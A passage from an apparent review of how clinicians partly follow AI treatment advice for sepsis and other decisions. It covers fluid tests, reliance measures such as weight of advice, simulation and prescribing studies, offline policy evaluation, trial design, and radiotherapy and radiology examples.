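They may have been too easily reassured, because the model's comparison of only 100 neighbours can miss large differences and is therefore weak evidence that the options are equally good. If 50 neighbours received each of two plans and about 30% died overall, the death rates would have to differ by about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A treatment that saved one patient in ten would usually go undetected.

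Without such prompts, fellows rarely considered several viable treatment paths. The researchers suggest this was because clinicians often dealt with uncertainty by gathering more information. That would make some apparent indecision reasonable, since a doctor has little need to choose between two complete plans when an hour's observation will rule one out.

### Small treatments, bedside tests and if-then plans

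A clinician can gather information by treating the patient. One fellow saw a mid-range risk score for the woman with possible liver failure and proposed rapidly giving her 250 to 500 millilitres of fluid to see how she responded. A clinician on one of the six care teams explained that a patient's response to treatment is diagnostic information.

Doctors call this a fluid challenge. Strictly, a patient responds if the fluid makes the heart pump appreciably more blood. The studies reviewed in *Fluid challenge in critically ill patients receiving haemodynamic monitoring* typically gave 500 millilitres over 20 minutes and counted a rise of at least 15% as a response. According to *Personalised fluid resuscitation in the ICU*, about half of the patients who received fluid based on an examination and simple pressure measurements did not respond.

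A fluid challenge is therefore a treatment with its own risks. *Fluid therapy in adults having non-cardiac surgery*, a review of fluid treatment during operations, makes this point and notes that 100 millilitres may be enough to show a response. A smaller dose does less harm to a patient who didn't need the fluid.

Raising the patient's legs gives similar information without adding fluid. It has roughly the effect of a 200 to 300 millilitre infusion, and the blood flows back when the legs come down. *A Physiologic Approach to Hemodynamic Monitoring and Optimizing Oxygen Delivery* cites a pooled analysis of 2,260 patients in which the test correctly identified 88% of those who would respond to fluid (sensitivity) and 92% of those who would not (specificity).

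Even a correct result doesn't determine the treatment. In *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis*, Araghi (2026) separates whether fluid will increase the heart's output from whether the lungs, kidneys and veins can absorb it without harm. Both answers can change during treatment, so doctors need to reassess both.

An if-then plan turns waiting into a decision. The doctor in the opening example has chosen what to do now, what to look for and how she will react. She has left open the part of the AI's advice she is least sure about. Her treatment over the first two hours would look the same if she had put off the vasopressor without deciding what would change her mind.

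The sign a clinician monitors has to suit the decision. According to the fluid-challenge review, changes in blood pressure are a poor guide to changes in the heart's output, though clinicians often rely on them. Measuring blood pressure makes sense for deciding whether the patient still needs a drug to raise it, but it is less reliable for deciding whether more fluid would help.

If-then plans also depend on the doctor returning to them. For *Phenotypes of Management Reasoning Struggle in Postgraduate Medical Education*, Parsons, Kelleher and colleagues (2026) interviewed the leaders of 15 US training programmes about 15 trainees who had needed extra help with management reasoning. Some could not change their plans. One kept to hers although the patient was visibly deteriorating and nurses repeatedly urged her to act. Others froze when there was no clear answer. These cases show how a sensible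 delay can go wrong, but not how common the problem is, because they were selected for serious difficulty.

The 2026 sepsis study may overestimate how often fellows would use a small treatment instead of a bedside test. When a fellow asked for more information, the interviewer asked what they would recommend without it. This ruled out the bedside test of raising the patient's legs but still allowed a small dose of fluid. But the care teams also talked about learning from a patient's response, so the interview procedure can't be the whole explanation.

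### When is it worth testing first?

A simple calculation can show when it is worth waiting for information. Suppose a doctor must choose between fluid and a vasopressor, and believes there is a 60% chance that the patient will respond to fluid. The scores below are invented and represent the patient's expected outcome, with 1 as the best possible.

| Decision | If the patient would respond to fluid (60%) | If the patient would not (40%) | Average |
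|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid now | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Vasopressor now | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Perfect test, then the better treatment | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 before the cost of delay |

The averages weight each score by its probability:

Fluid: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.78

Vasopressor: 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.77

Test first: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.86

The test raises the expected score by 0.08 over the best immediate choice. This difference is the value of the information. Testing first is better only if the delay and any harm from the test together lower the expected score by less than 0.08.

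Now suppose the AI recommends an immediate vasopressor and the doctor prefers fluid. If they have the same information, choosing one treatment over the other changes the expected outcome by only 0.01, while testing first could improve it by eight times as much. Testing helps because one treatment is better for any particular patient, by 0.15 or 0.20, even though the two are almost equal on average. A doctor who chose between them arbitrarily would miss the chance to find out which one this patient needs.

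Real tests are sometimes wrong. If the doctor follows the result of a test with the accuracy reported for raising the legs, the average score is about 0.84. The test then adds about 0.06 to the average score, instead of the 0.08 that a perfect test would add. With a fluid challenge, the trial dose may also harm patients who don't respond. If it lowers their scores by 0.05, the average score falls by 0.02, because they make up 40% of the patients.

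A test is worth much less to a doctor who is already nearly sure. If a patient has a 95% chance of responding to fluid, giving it immediately scores 0.885, and even a perfect test raises this only to 0.895. A test that could not change the treatment would be worth nothing, however accurate.

The harm from delay depends on the patient. Raising the legs takes about five minutes, and a typical fluid challenge takes 20. A stable patient may lose little in that time, but for a patient in unstable shock, the harm from waiting could outweigh the benefit of the information. A doctor who postpones the AI's recommended vasopressor only for stable patients may therefore be responding to the risk of delay, without having changed her opinion of the AI.

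### Decisions that follow a protocol and decisions that don't

Clinicians have less reason to weigh options when a protocol specifies the next step. The care teams in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* readily started fluid, antibiotics and vasopressors when they first suspected sepsis, because they considered delay more harmful than overtreatment. They did not expect AI information to change these decisions. At most, they wanted it to confirm that they were following the guidelines or to remind colleagues who had not memorised them.

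Other decisions vary from doctor to doctor. Several experienced clinicians said their approach to how much fluid to give differed from their colleagues'. It was also unclear when to withdraw treatments as a patient recovered, and many teams removed them one at a time to make sure the patient remained stable. Clinicians were more interested in AI for these discretionary decisions, particularly if it could show them what had happened to similar patients.

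A single treatment can involve both kinds of decision. *Septic shock in the era of precision medicine* argues that the guideline's initial 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram should be a starting point, with doctors checking as they go whether each further amount is helping. A doctor might follow the protocol in starting fluid, then use her own judgment about when to stop.

Clinicians also disagree about which cases call for judgment. The researchers chose all four patients in the think-aloud study for their complexity, but many fellows found some of them straightforward. A fellow who sees only one sensible plan does not need help comparing several, even if a colleague would find the same patient difficult.

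*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast among clinicians in one US hospital system, who were asked about a hypothetical 54-year-old man with septic shock. They were sceptical of AI advice on his first fluid treatment and on antibiotics for an uncomplicated infection. They were more open to advice on later fluid, the choice of vasopressor and whether to start corticosteroids, often on condition that they trusted the underlying data. Only three physicians and two advanced practice providers answered these questions, and the researchers decided through discussion where the answers fell on a scale of openness. The result is therefore consistent with what the care teams said but provides little further support for it.

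In the same researchers' survey of 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians, fewer said they would trust AI recommendations for sicker patients. About 75% said they would trust them for a stable patient on an ordinary ward, compared with 47% for a deteriorating patient and 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care. This suggests that clinicians may not simply want more AI help as decisions become harder.

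The severity of a patient's illness is different from how much discretion the clinician has, though. A critically ill patient may need an immediate treatment that every protocol recommends, while a stable patient may require a difficult decision about when to stop a drug. Mistakes are also more dangerous when the patient is critically ill, so a clinician could welcome the AI's information about a hard decision and still be reluctant to act on its recommendation.

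The survey respondents' preferences don't fully match the protocol distinction either. The use of AI they most often said they wanted was antibiotic selection, with 41 choices, compared with 24 for fluid management and 18 for vasopressor management. Antibiotics were one of the two areas in which the five interviewed clinicians had been sceptical, but their scenario described an uncomplicated case. Choosing an antibiotic for a patient with resistant bacteria or several allergies requires much more judgment, and the survey had no question about which kind of case respondents had in mind.

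## How can partial reliance be measured?

To measure partial reliance, a researcher needs to know three things about each component of a plan: what the clinician intended before the advice, what the AI recommended, and what the clinician then did. Concordance, the simplest measure, uses only the last two.

### Why agreement does not show influence

Concordance can overstate the AI's influence, as it did in the 2023 think-aloud study, where most complete matches seem to have come from clinicians who would have chosen that plan anyway. It can also understate it. If a doctor plans to give a litre of fluid, sees a recommendation of 250 millilitres and gives 500, the AI may have halved her dose, but her decision still counts as disagreement.

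The result also depends on whether every component has to match or one is enough. For doses, the researcher must also decide how large a difference still counts as agreement. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* counted clinicians as agreeing with an expert panel if they changed the dose in the same direction and came within 20% of the panel's figure. A doctor who gives 400 millilitres after the AI advises 250 would count as disagreeing with it under a 20% margin but as agreeing under a 60% margin.

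Recording a person's decision before they see the AI's advice helps distinguish people who changed their answer from those who already agreed with the AI. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded it. Eight reported a "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. This measure misses anyone who moved only part of the way toward the AI's answer.

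### Weight of advice

Weight of advice measures how far a person moved towards the recommendation, as a share of the distance she could have moved:

Weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor plans to give 500 millilitres of fluid and no vasopressor. The AI recommends 250 millilitres and a low dose of norepinephrine. She reduces the fluid to 400 millilitres and still gives no norepinephrine. Her weight of advice for fluid is (400 − 500) / (250 − 500) = 0.4. For the vasopressor it is 0, because she did not change the dose. A binary record would show only that she rejected the advice.

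Other final doses give less tidy results:

| First plan (mL) | Advice (mL) | Final dose (mL) | Weight of advice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 250 | 1 | Adopted the advice |
| 500 | 250 | 200 | 1.2 | Went past the advice |
| 500 | 250 | 600 | −0.4 | Moved away from the advice |
| 500 | 500 | 400 | Undefined | Agreed at first, then changed her mind |

The last value is undefined because the formula divides by zero when the first plan matches the advice. If researchers drop such cases, their average covers only initial disagreements. Near-matches can produce extreme values. If the doctor plans 500 millilitres, the AI recommends 490 and she gives 450, her weight of advice is 5, and a few values like that can dominate an average.

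Researchers can reduce the problem by cutting off values below 0 and above 1, but this hides doctors who react against the advice. Ignoring minus signs is worse, because a doctor who moves away from the advice then scores the same as one who moves towards it. Published versions of the formula also differ. Raees and Papangelis invert it in their appendix, which would make the doctor's score for fluid 2.5 and leave her score for the refused vasopressor undefined.

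Averaging across components can also hide differences in how doctors use the advice. The doctor's average is 0.2, but so is the average of a doctor who moves a fifth of the way towards the advice on both treatments, or of one who fully adopts the fluid advice and moves away from the vasopressor advice by 0.6. Their patients receive quite different treatment. Averaging across patients can mislead in the same way. If Dr Adams and Dr Berg from the earlier example initially disagreed with every component, both would average 0.5, although Dr Adams follows the whole plan for half of her patients and Dr Berg follows only the fluid advice for all of his.

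Some components, such as the choice of drug, don't fit on a scale because there is no halfway point between two drugs. Timing can fit on one. If a doctor plans to start a vasopressor in four hours, the AI recommends starting now, and she starts in two hours, her weight of advice is 0.5. But the doctor in the opening example will start the drug only if the patient's blood pressure stays low, so her plan has no start time to put into the formula.

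People sometimes change their minds when asked the same question twice, so even a value within the expected range doesn't prove that the advice caused the change. A comparison group that decides twice without advice would show how often people change their minds anyway.

### Was the reliance appropriate?

A weight of advice of 0.4 does not tell us whether the doctor should have moved at all. For that, researchers compare her first decision, the advice and her final decision with a correct answer. Raees and Papangelis set out three ways of classifying the eight possible combinations:

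| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not classified | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not classified | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
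| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not classified | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not classified | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view ignores the first decision, so someone who was wrong before the advice arrived and stayed wrong counts as over-reliant even if she never read the advice. The appropriateness view covers only the four outcomes introduced earlier, in which either the person's first decision or the AI's advice was right, but not both. Researchers use these outcomes to calculate two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the right answer when her first decision was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance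 is how often she kept her first decision when it was right and the advice was wrong.

The dominance view is about whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. Its labels can be confusing, because "beneficial over-reliance" means correcting a mistake by following good advice, which is not over-reliance in the usual sense.

All three work best when there are only two possible answers. Then, if the person and the AI are both wrong, they must agree, so leaving the case out loses little. With doses, they can be wrong in different directions. Suppose 400 millilitres was the best dose for the patient in the fluid example. The doctor's 500 was too high, the AI's 250 was too low, and she reached the right dose by moving towards the advice. The appropriateness view leaves her case out, and the dominance view classes it as "beneficial under-reliance", although she would have given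 the wrong dose without the advice.

A similar failure occurs when a plan has several parts. For example, a patient may need fluid but no vasopressor. The doctor intends to give neither, the AI recommends both, and she ends up giving only the fluid. If we score whole plans, she was wrong at first, the AI was wrong and her final plan was right, so the appropriateness view again omits her case, even though her partial reliance succeeded. Scoring each component separately describes the case better, as correct AI reliance for the fluid and correct self-reliance for the vasopressor.

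Scoring each component separately assumes that each has its own right answer, but the right dose of vasopressor may depend on how much fluid the patient gets. One partial remedy is to arrange the combinations of doses in a grid and treat neighbouring combinations as close to each other, instead of scoring each choice as right or wrong.

These measures don't help when nobody knows the right answer. Raees and Papangelis acknowledge that researchers have mostly tested them on classification tasks with a fixed answer, where participants either accept or reject the advice. The participants in 20 of their 22 studies were novices. For sepsis, researchers can usually do no more than ask experts which plans are clearly dangerous.

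### A simulated ward with safe and unsafe advice

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They placed 38 intensive care physicians, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials. For each patient, the physician prescribed hourly doses of fluid and norepinephrine, saw an AI recommendation and prescribed again. The physician also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

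The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves but told participants that the AI had performed well on past records. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones were extreme under- or overdoses of one or both drugs, such as a large vasopressor increase for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. According to a companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors who piloted the cases agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings. These doctors belonged to the critical care research group at the researchers' university, so their agreement is not fully independent support.

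Physicians changed at least one dose in 105 trials (46%). They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract reports 92% for the unsafe recommendations because it includes cases in which physicians did not stop the recommendation but asked for a senior colleague's opinion, on the assumption that the colleague would probably have rejected it.

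A request for help is weak evidence that the physician had spotted the danger, although the assumption is reasonable. Physicians wanted a second opinion in 40% of trials before they saw any advice. The share rose to 57% after unsafe advice, so the advice prompted some of the requests, but probably not all. The 29% for safe advice also excludes requests for help, so it is comparable with the 83%, not the 92%.

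Weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, despite the large difference in stopping. The two measures concern different decisions, so a physician can refuse to let a machine carry out a plan and still move her own prescription towards it.

The same weight of advice can also correspond to very different changes in dose. Suppose two physicians each plan to give norepinephrine at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute. One is advised to give 0.20 and chooses 0.11. The other is advised to give 0.90 and chooses 0.18. Both have moved a tenth of the way toward the advice, but the second physician's increase is eight times as large.

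The average changes in the simulation show why it matters to report each drug separately:

| Average change in dose | After safe advice | After unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid (mL per hour) | 80 | 40 |
| Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Physicians changed their fluid doses more after safe advice and their vasopressor doses more after unsafe advice. Festor and colleagues suggest that unsafe advice had less influence because it was far from normal practice. This explanation fits the fluid results but not the vasopressor results. They do not explain in the main text how they combined the two drugs into one weight of advice, or what they did when a physician's first dose already matched the advice. The lack of a significant difference is therefore hard to interpret, and it doesn't show that physicians treated safe and unsafe advice alike.

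Some of the recorded doses might not have been final. In one scenario, the unsafe advice shifted vasopressor prescriptions in the group as a whole, but apparently not among physicians who had declined a second opinion. The physicians it influenced most tended to want a second opinion, and on a real ward they might have changed the dose again after getting one.

Visual attention turned out to be a poor measure of reliance. The 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking data looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look significantly more at its explanations or at the patient's chart and monitor. A physician who looks more at a recommendation may be coming to accept it or wondering what is wrong with it.

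The simulation was more realistic than a case on a computer screen, but participants still had to choose a dose for the next hour. Intensive care doctors more often set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the drug to reach it. Participants also could not see how a patient responded and then decide again, so the study could not record whether they would have postponed a component of the decision. Festor and colleagues accept that their deliberately extreme definition of "unsafe" may have made bad advice easier to catch than it would be in practice.

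### The earlier prescribing experiment

The same research group had already measured influence without asking doctors for a decision before showing them advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) showed 86 intensive care doctors patients on a computer. The doctors saw only the clinical data for some patients, and for others they also saw the doses that past doctors had given in similar cases, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare prescriptions with and without advice.

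Prescriptions made with the AI's advice differed from the no-advice group's by an average of 90 millilitres per hour for fluids and 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute for vasopressors. Both differences were statistically significant. Adding an explanation made little further difference.

This design prevents doctors from changing their minds just because they were asked twice. It cannot give an individual doctor's weight of advice, though, because nobody knows what she would have prescribed without the AI. Differences in either direction also count as positive in the 90-millilitre figure, so ordinary disagreement between doctors adds to it. Doctors who saw their peers' doses differed from the no-advice group by 70 millilitres per hour, which was far from statistically significant. Much of the 90 millilitres may therefore be ordinary variation.

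The spread of doses changed as well as the average. Doctors' prescriptions varied more when a recommendation was higher than the no-advice group's usual dose, and less when it was lower. Some doctors may have followed the higher recommendations while others prescribed what they would have without advice, though the experiment can't confirm this. Reporting both the average and the spread would at least reveal such a pattern.

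Nagendran and colleagues also found that doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. Asking clinicians how much they relied on an AI therefore cannot replace recording what they prescribed.

### Estimating the value of advice from old records

The measures discussed so far describe how far clinicians followed advice, but developers of treatment models want to know how patients would do if clinicians followed all of it. They usually estimate this from records of patients who were treated without the AI. These records include outcomes only for the treatments patients received, so developers look for patients whose treatment happened to match what the AI would have recommended.

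Weighted importance sampling is a common way to do this. For each treatment decision, the developer divides the probability that the AI's policy would choose the treatment by the probability that clinicians would choose it. Multiplying these ratios over a patient's whole stay gives the patient's weight, w. The estimated value of the policy is then

Value = Σ wR / Σ w

where R is the patient's outcome, here +100 for survival and −100 for death, ignoring any discount for time. A matching patient whose treatment was rare gets a large weight, because he has to stand in for all the similar patients who would have received that treatment under the AI.

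Take three invented patients with two treatment periods each, and a policy that always chooses the recommended treatment:

| Patient | Period 1 | Period 2 | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Matched; clinicians chose this 50% of the time | Matched; 50% | 1 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 4 | Survived |
| B | Matched; 10% | Matched; 50% | 1 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 20 | Died |
| C | Matched; 50% | Received the fluid but not the vasopressor | 0 | Survived |

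The estimate is (4 × 100 − 20 × 100) / 24, or about −67, and Patient B's data almost entirely determine it. Dividing by the number of patients instead of the total weight would give −533, which is impossible on a scale from −100 to 100. Dividing by the total weight avoids this problem but introduces some bias.

Patient C has no effect on the estimate, because one departure from the recommended plan reduces his weight to zero. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explain that this is a serious problem in sepsis, because a patient's record can contain up to 20 treatment decisions, with survival known only at the end, and few patients' treatment matches a policy at every decision. The paper's estimates for a learned policy, physicians' practice, random treatment and no treatment were too close and too uncertain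 to support firm conclusions.

Researchers measure the loss of information with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is about 1.4 for the three patients above. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), one learned policy had an effective sample size of 1 out of 500 patients. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs to prevent clots after a stroke, the effective sample size was about 94 out of 44,894.

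The patients who do match may also be unusual. Critics of the AI Clinician found that a policy of never giving any drug often scored better than clinicians. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this estimate uses only patients who received no drugs, and that these patients were the healthiest. They argued that their own model did not benefit in this way because, on average, it recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave. But they agreed that the records support little inference about the AI's or the clinicians' choices where the two differ.

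Sivaraman and colleagues checked their rebuilt AI Clinician with weighted importance sampling, which gave it a score of 83.8. Ignoring the discount for time, that score corresponds to a death rate of about 8%, compared with 22.5% in the records used for the original model. Even an exact estimate would not justify expecting anything like this improvement on a ward, because it assumes that clinicians follow every recommendation.

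A doctor who follows half of the components of the AI's advice is carrying out a third policy, which could be better or worse than both the AI's policy and the clinicians', so we can't estimate its score by taking a point between theirs. In principle, weighted importance sampling could evaluate this policy too, but the developer would need to know how likely the doctor is to choose each treatment after seeing the advice. The developer can't learn this from records made before the AI existed, which also lack some of what the doctor sees at the bedside.

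### What a live trial should record

Only a trial with real patients can show what happens when clinicians use AI advice in their own way. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that such use makes the AI harder to evaluate, because the more freely clinicians fit it into their usual practice, the less a count of accepted recommendations reveals about its effect. They call for measures of partial and delayed acceptance but do not say what these should be.

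Checking whether patients do better when clinicians follow the advice, as two study participants suggested, can mislead because clinicians may be more willing to follow it for patients who were likely to survive anyway. Suppose the AI has no effect on survival. Of 100 stable patients, 10% die, and clinicians follow the advice for 80 of them. Of 100 unstable patients, 40% die, and clinicians follow the advice for only 20. Mortality is then 16% where clinicians followed the advice and 34% where they didn't.

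A trial avoids this by randomly assigning patients, or whole intensive care units, to care with or without the advice, and comparing everyone in one group with everyone in the other. Patients whose doctors ignored the AI must stay in the AI group. Assigning whole units prevents doctors from using what they learn from the AI on patients in the comparison group.

The AI should also produce recommendations for the comparison group that clinicians don't see. Researchers can then measure how often care matches each component of the recommendation in both groups, without asking clinicians to record a decision before seeing the advice. If clinicians start the vasopressor at the recommended time for 50% of patients with the advice and 35% without it, the advice increased agreement by 15 percentage points.

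To find out how individual clinicians used the advice, the trial needs more detailed records:

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Each recommended component, when it appeared and whether the clinician saw it | Unseen advice can't explain a decision |
| The clinician's plan before the advice, for a random sample of decisions | Gives a weight of advice for each dose, and shows whether stating a plan first changes behaviour |
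| The plan after the advice, including any condition and when to reassess | Separates postponing a treatment from refusing it |
| Doses given and exact times | Shows whether the clinician carried out the plan |
| Reasons for departing from the advice | Identifies information that the AI lacked |
| Deaths, organ function and harms such as fluid overload | Shows whether care improved |

Records of what clinicians did with each component of the advice can also help explain why a trial found no benefit. Suppose the advice changes treatment for one patient in five and lowers those patients' risk of death by five percentage points. Mortality across the whole group then falls by only one point. Detecting a one-point fall takes roughly 25 times as many patients as detecting a five-point fall, so a trial of ordinary size would probably miss it. Without these records, nobody could tell whether the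 advice was poor or clinicians had seldom used it.

Even a successful trial would show only that offering the advice helped, not which component was responsible. Researchers could test the components separately by randomly assigning units to see the fluid advice, the vasopressor advice, both or neither. This would require an even larger trial, but it would not rely on clinicians' own choices about which advice to follow.

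## Does partial reliance appear in other medical decisions?

Clinicians outside intensive care also follow AI advice in part, but how they do so depends on the decision. In one study, cancer doctors changed about half of their radiotherapy doses after seeing an AI's figure, mostly moving them toward it. In another, lung radiologists accepted some of the spots an AI had marked on a scan and dismissed others. Breast radiologists at the same hospital also received separate marks but rarely used them.

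### Radiotherapy: moving along a dose scale

Doctors usually give radiotherapy as a series of doses called fractions, measured in grays (Gy). A higher dose is more likely to control the tumour but also more likely to injure healthy tissue. In response-adaptive radiotherapy, which is not yet standard practice, doctors check the patient's response partway through the course and adjust the dose of the remaining fractions.

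In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) asked physicians and residents at two US institutions to choose these doses with an AI system called ARCliDS. Nine clinicians each assessed eight past patients with lung cancer, and eight clinicians each assessed nine with liver cancer. They entered a dose, saw the AI's recommendation, then entered a dose again. The screen also showed the AI's estimates of tumour control and tissue damage across the whole range of possible doses.

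The AI recommended a single number, the dose per fraction, so clinicians could only adjust the dose, not accept one treatment and refuse another. The dose could range from 1.5 to 4 Gy for lung cancer and from 1 to 15 Gy for liver cancer. Clinicians changed 41 of 72 lung decisions (57%) and 34 of 72 liver decisions (47%), mostly toward the AI's dose. These counts include every change, so they don't separate adopting the AI's dose exactly from moving only partway toward it.

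The further a clinician's first dose was from the AI's, the more she tended to change it (the correlation was 0.53 for lung and 0.60 for liver). Niraula and colleagues take this as a sign of the AI's influence, but some correlation would appear even if the AI had no influence, because both the distance and the change are calculated from the first dose. Suppose a doctor who normally favours 2.2 Gy enters 3 Gy for one patient, and the AI recommends 2.4. If she reconsiders and returns to 2.2, she will seem to have followed the AI. No group in the study decided twice without advice, so we can't tell how much of the change the AI caused.

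Average doses showed little of this. In most comparisons by clinician or by patient, the doses before and after the advice did not differ significantly. Each comparison covered only eight or nine decisions, so it could easily have missed a real shift. In the 2023 sepsis study, too, individual decisions changed while the overall measure stayed nearly constant.

When clinicians changed their decisions, they mostly raised the dose for lung patients (31 of 41 changes) and lowered it for liver patients (25 of 34). The liver model was built on data from 99 patients, 95 of whom had achieved tumour control, so it predicted good control at almost any dose. A clinician who believed this prediction would see little benefit in a high dose and could lower it to reduce the risk of liver damage.

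One clinician who took part in both halves of the study changed none of the lung doses, commenting that several major trials had shown no benefit from raising the dose. For one liver patient, however, the same clinician lowered the dose from 7 Gy to 4 Gy after the AI recommended 4.2 Gy. The clinician commented that tumour control looked nearly the same at every dose, so leaving out the last two fractions should be an option. The form could not record that plan because it required a dose of at least 1 Gy. The AI's outcome estimates may have influenced this decision more than its recommendation did, even though the weight of advice, 1.07, looks like complete adoption.

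Other clinicians also bypassed the recommendation and used the outcome estimates to choose their own dose, sometimes to reduce the risk of complications. A clinician can do this even when their first dose matches the AI's. The weight of advice is then undefined, even though the AI's information has changed the treatment.

The more clinicians trusted a recommendation, the closer their final dose tended to be to it, with correlations of 0.59 for lung and 0.70 for liver. One clinician was an exception, giving the AI the highest trust rating for all eight lung patients but changing no doses. Niraula and colleagues count this clinician among those who did not believe in the system, but someone who already largely agreed with the AI could have behaved the same way.

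As in sepsis, nobody knows which doses were best. The researchers therefore scored decisions with the AI's own estimates, multiplying the probability of tumour control by the probability of avoiding complications. A dose with an 80% chance of control and a 20% chance of complications would score 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For decisions that clinicians changed, the average score rose by 0.001 for lung and 0.006 for liver, and the median for lung fell slightly.

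Niraula and colleagues interpret the results as an overall improvement, but the gains are tiny. The test is also circular because the developers trained ARCliDS to maximise a reward based on this same formula, so moving towards its advice should tend to raise the score whether or not patients would benefit.

Clinicians agreed with one another slightly more after seeing the advice. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the figure for individual clinicians rose from 0.14 to 0.22 for lung and from 0.16 to 0.26 for liver, with wide margins of error. We would expect some convergence when everyone sees the same recommendation, even if it were wrong.

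### Radiology: accepting some marks and dismissing others

Diagnosis can also have separable parts. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is based on ten months of fieldwork, starting in January 2019, on 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. The AI tools are now old, but the study shows what doctors did with real patients and workloads. In all three departments, radiologists made their own judgment before opening the AI's result, which usually differed from theirs and came without reasons.

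In the lung department, the AI circled possible nodules (small spots that may be cancer) on CT scans. One radiologist finished his own search and then found that the AI had marked three places he had not. He examined each one, rejected one, and added the other two to his findings. He made a yes-or-no decision about each mark, but his final report followed only part of the AI's output.

Lebovitz and colleagues call this kind of checking "AI interrogation". The AI did not explain its marks, so lung radiologists looked for their own evidence. They zoomed in on a marked area, changed the contrast, scrolled through the neighbouring images and compared earlier scans. They could often identify the cause of the AI's error, such as a piece of bone that resembled a nodule.

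The breast department's AI also marked separate areas on mammograms, but radiologists usually glanced at a mark they disagreed with and dismissed it. On a typical day, each radiologist assessed more than 100 patients, spending under three minutes on each on average. They also found it harder to judge whether an abnormality was malignant than to find it, and a mark alone gave them little help with that judgment.

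In the third department, radiologists estimated children's bone age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with textbook images spaced at one-year intervals. The AI gave its estimate in years and months. A radiologist who thought a child's bones looked eight years old and saw an AI estimate of ten could have settled on nine, but the radiologists rarely changed their estimates. One put a child's bone age between eight and nine, saw that the AI's estimate was close to ten, looked at the same images again and kept her first answer.

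Separate marks and numerical scales therefore make partial reliance possible but do not ensure it. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists are more likely to check an AI's result when the tool can reduce their uncertainty and they have time and good material to check it against. For example, radiologists can view a CT scan in many ways, but they can do little more with a single hand X-ray than look at it again. The departments differed in several of these respects at once, so the study cannot show which mattered most.

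The study describes patterns of behaviour and does not count how many marks radiologists accepted. For each mark, it recorded only whether they accepted or rejected it. It also did not follow patients long enough to establish whether the lung radiologists accepted the right marks or whether the breast radiologists dismissed anything important.

### Radiology: combining two probabilities

An AI can also estimate the probability of an abnormality, which a radiologist can use to adjust her own estimate. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) tested how well radiologists do this. In the study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They used a slider to record how likely each possible abnormality was. Unless they had definitely ruled an abnormality out, they also said whether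 they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

The experiment varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Some radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the AI, in sessions at least two weeks apart. Others always gave their unaided assessments first. To judge accuracy, the researchers averaged the probabilities given by five experienced chest radiologists and counted an abnormality as present if the average was above 50%. This reference answer is expert opinion, not proof of disease.

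The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their own probability estimates towards them, but their average accuracy did not improve. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also improved accuracy for radiologists who were unsure and reduced it for those who were confident. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, did improve average accuracy.

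Agarwal and colleagues explain these results with a model of how a radiologist combines the two sources:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from her own information)

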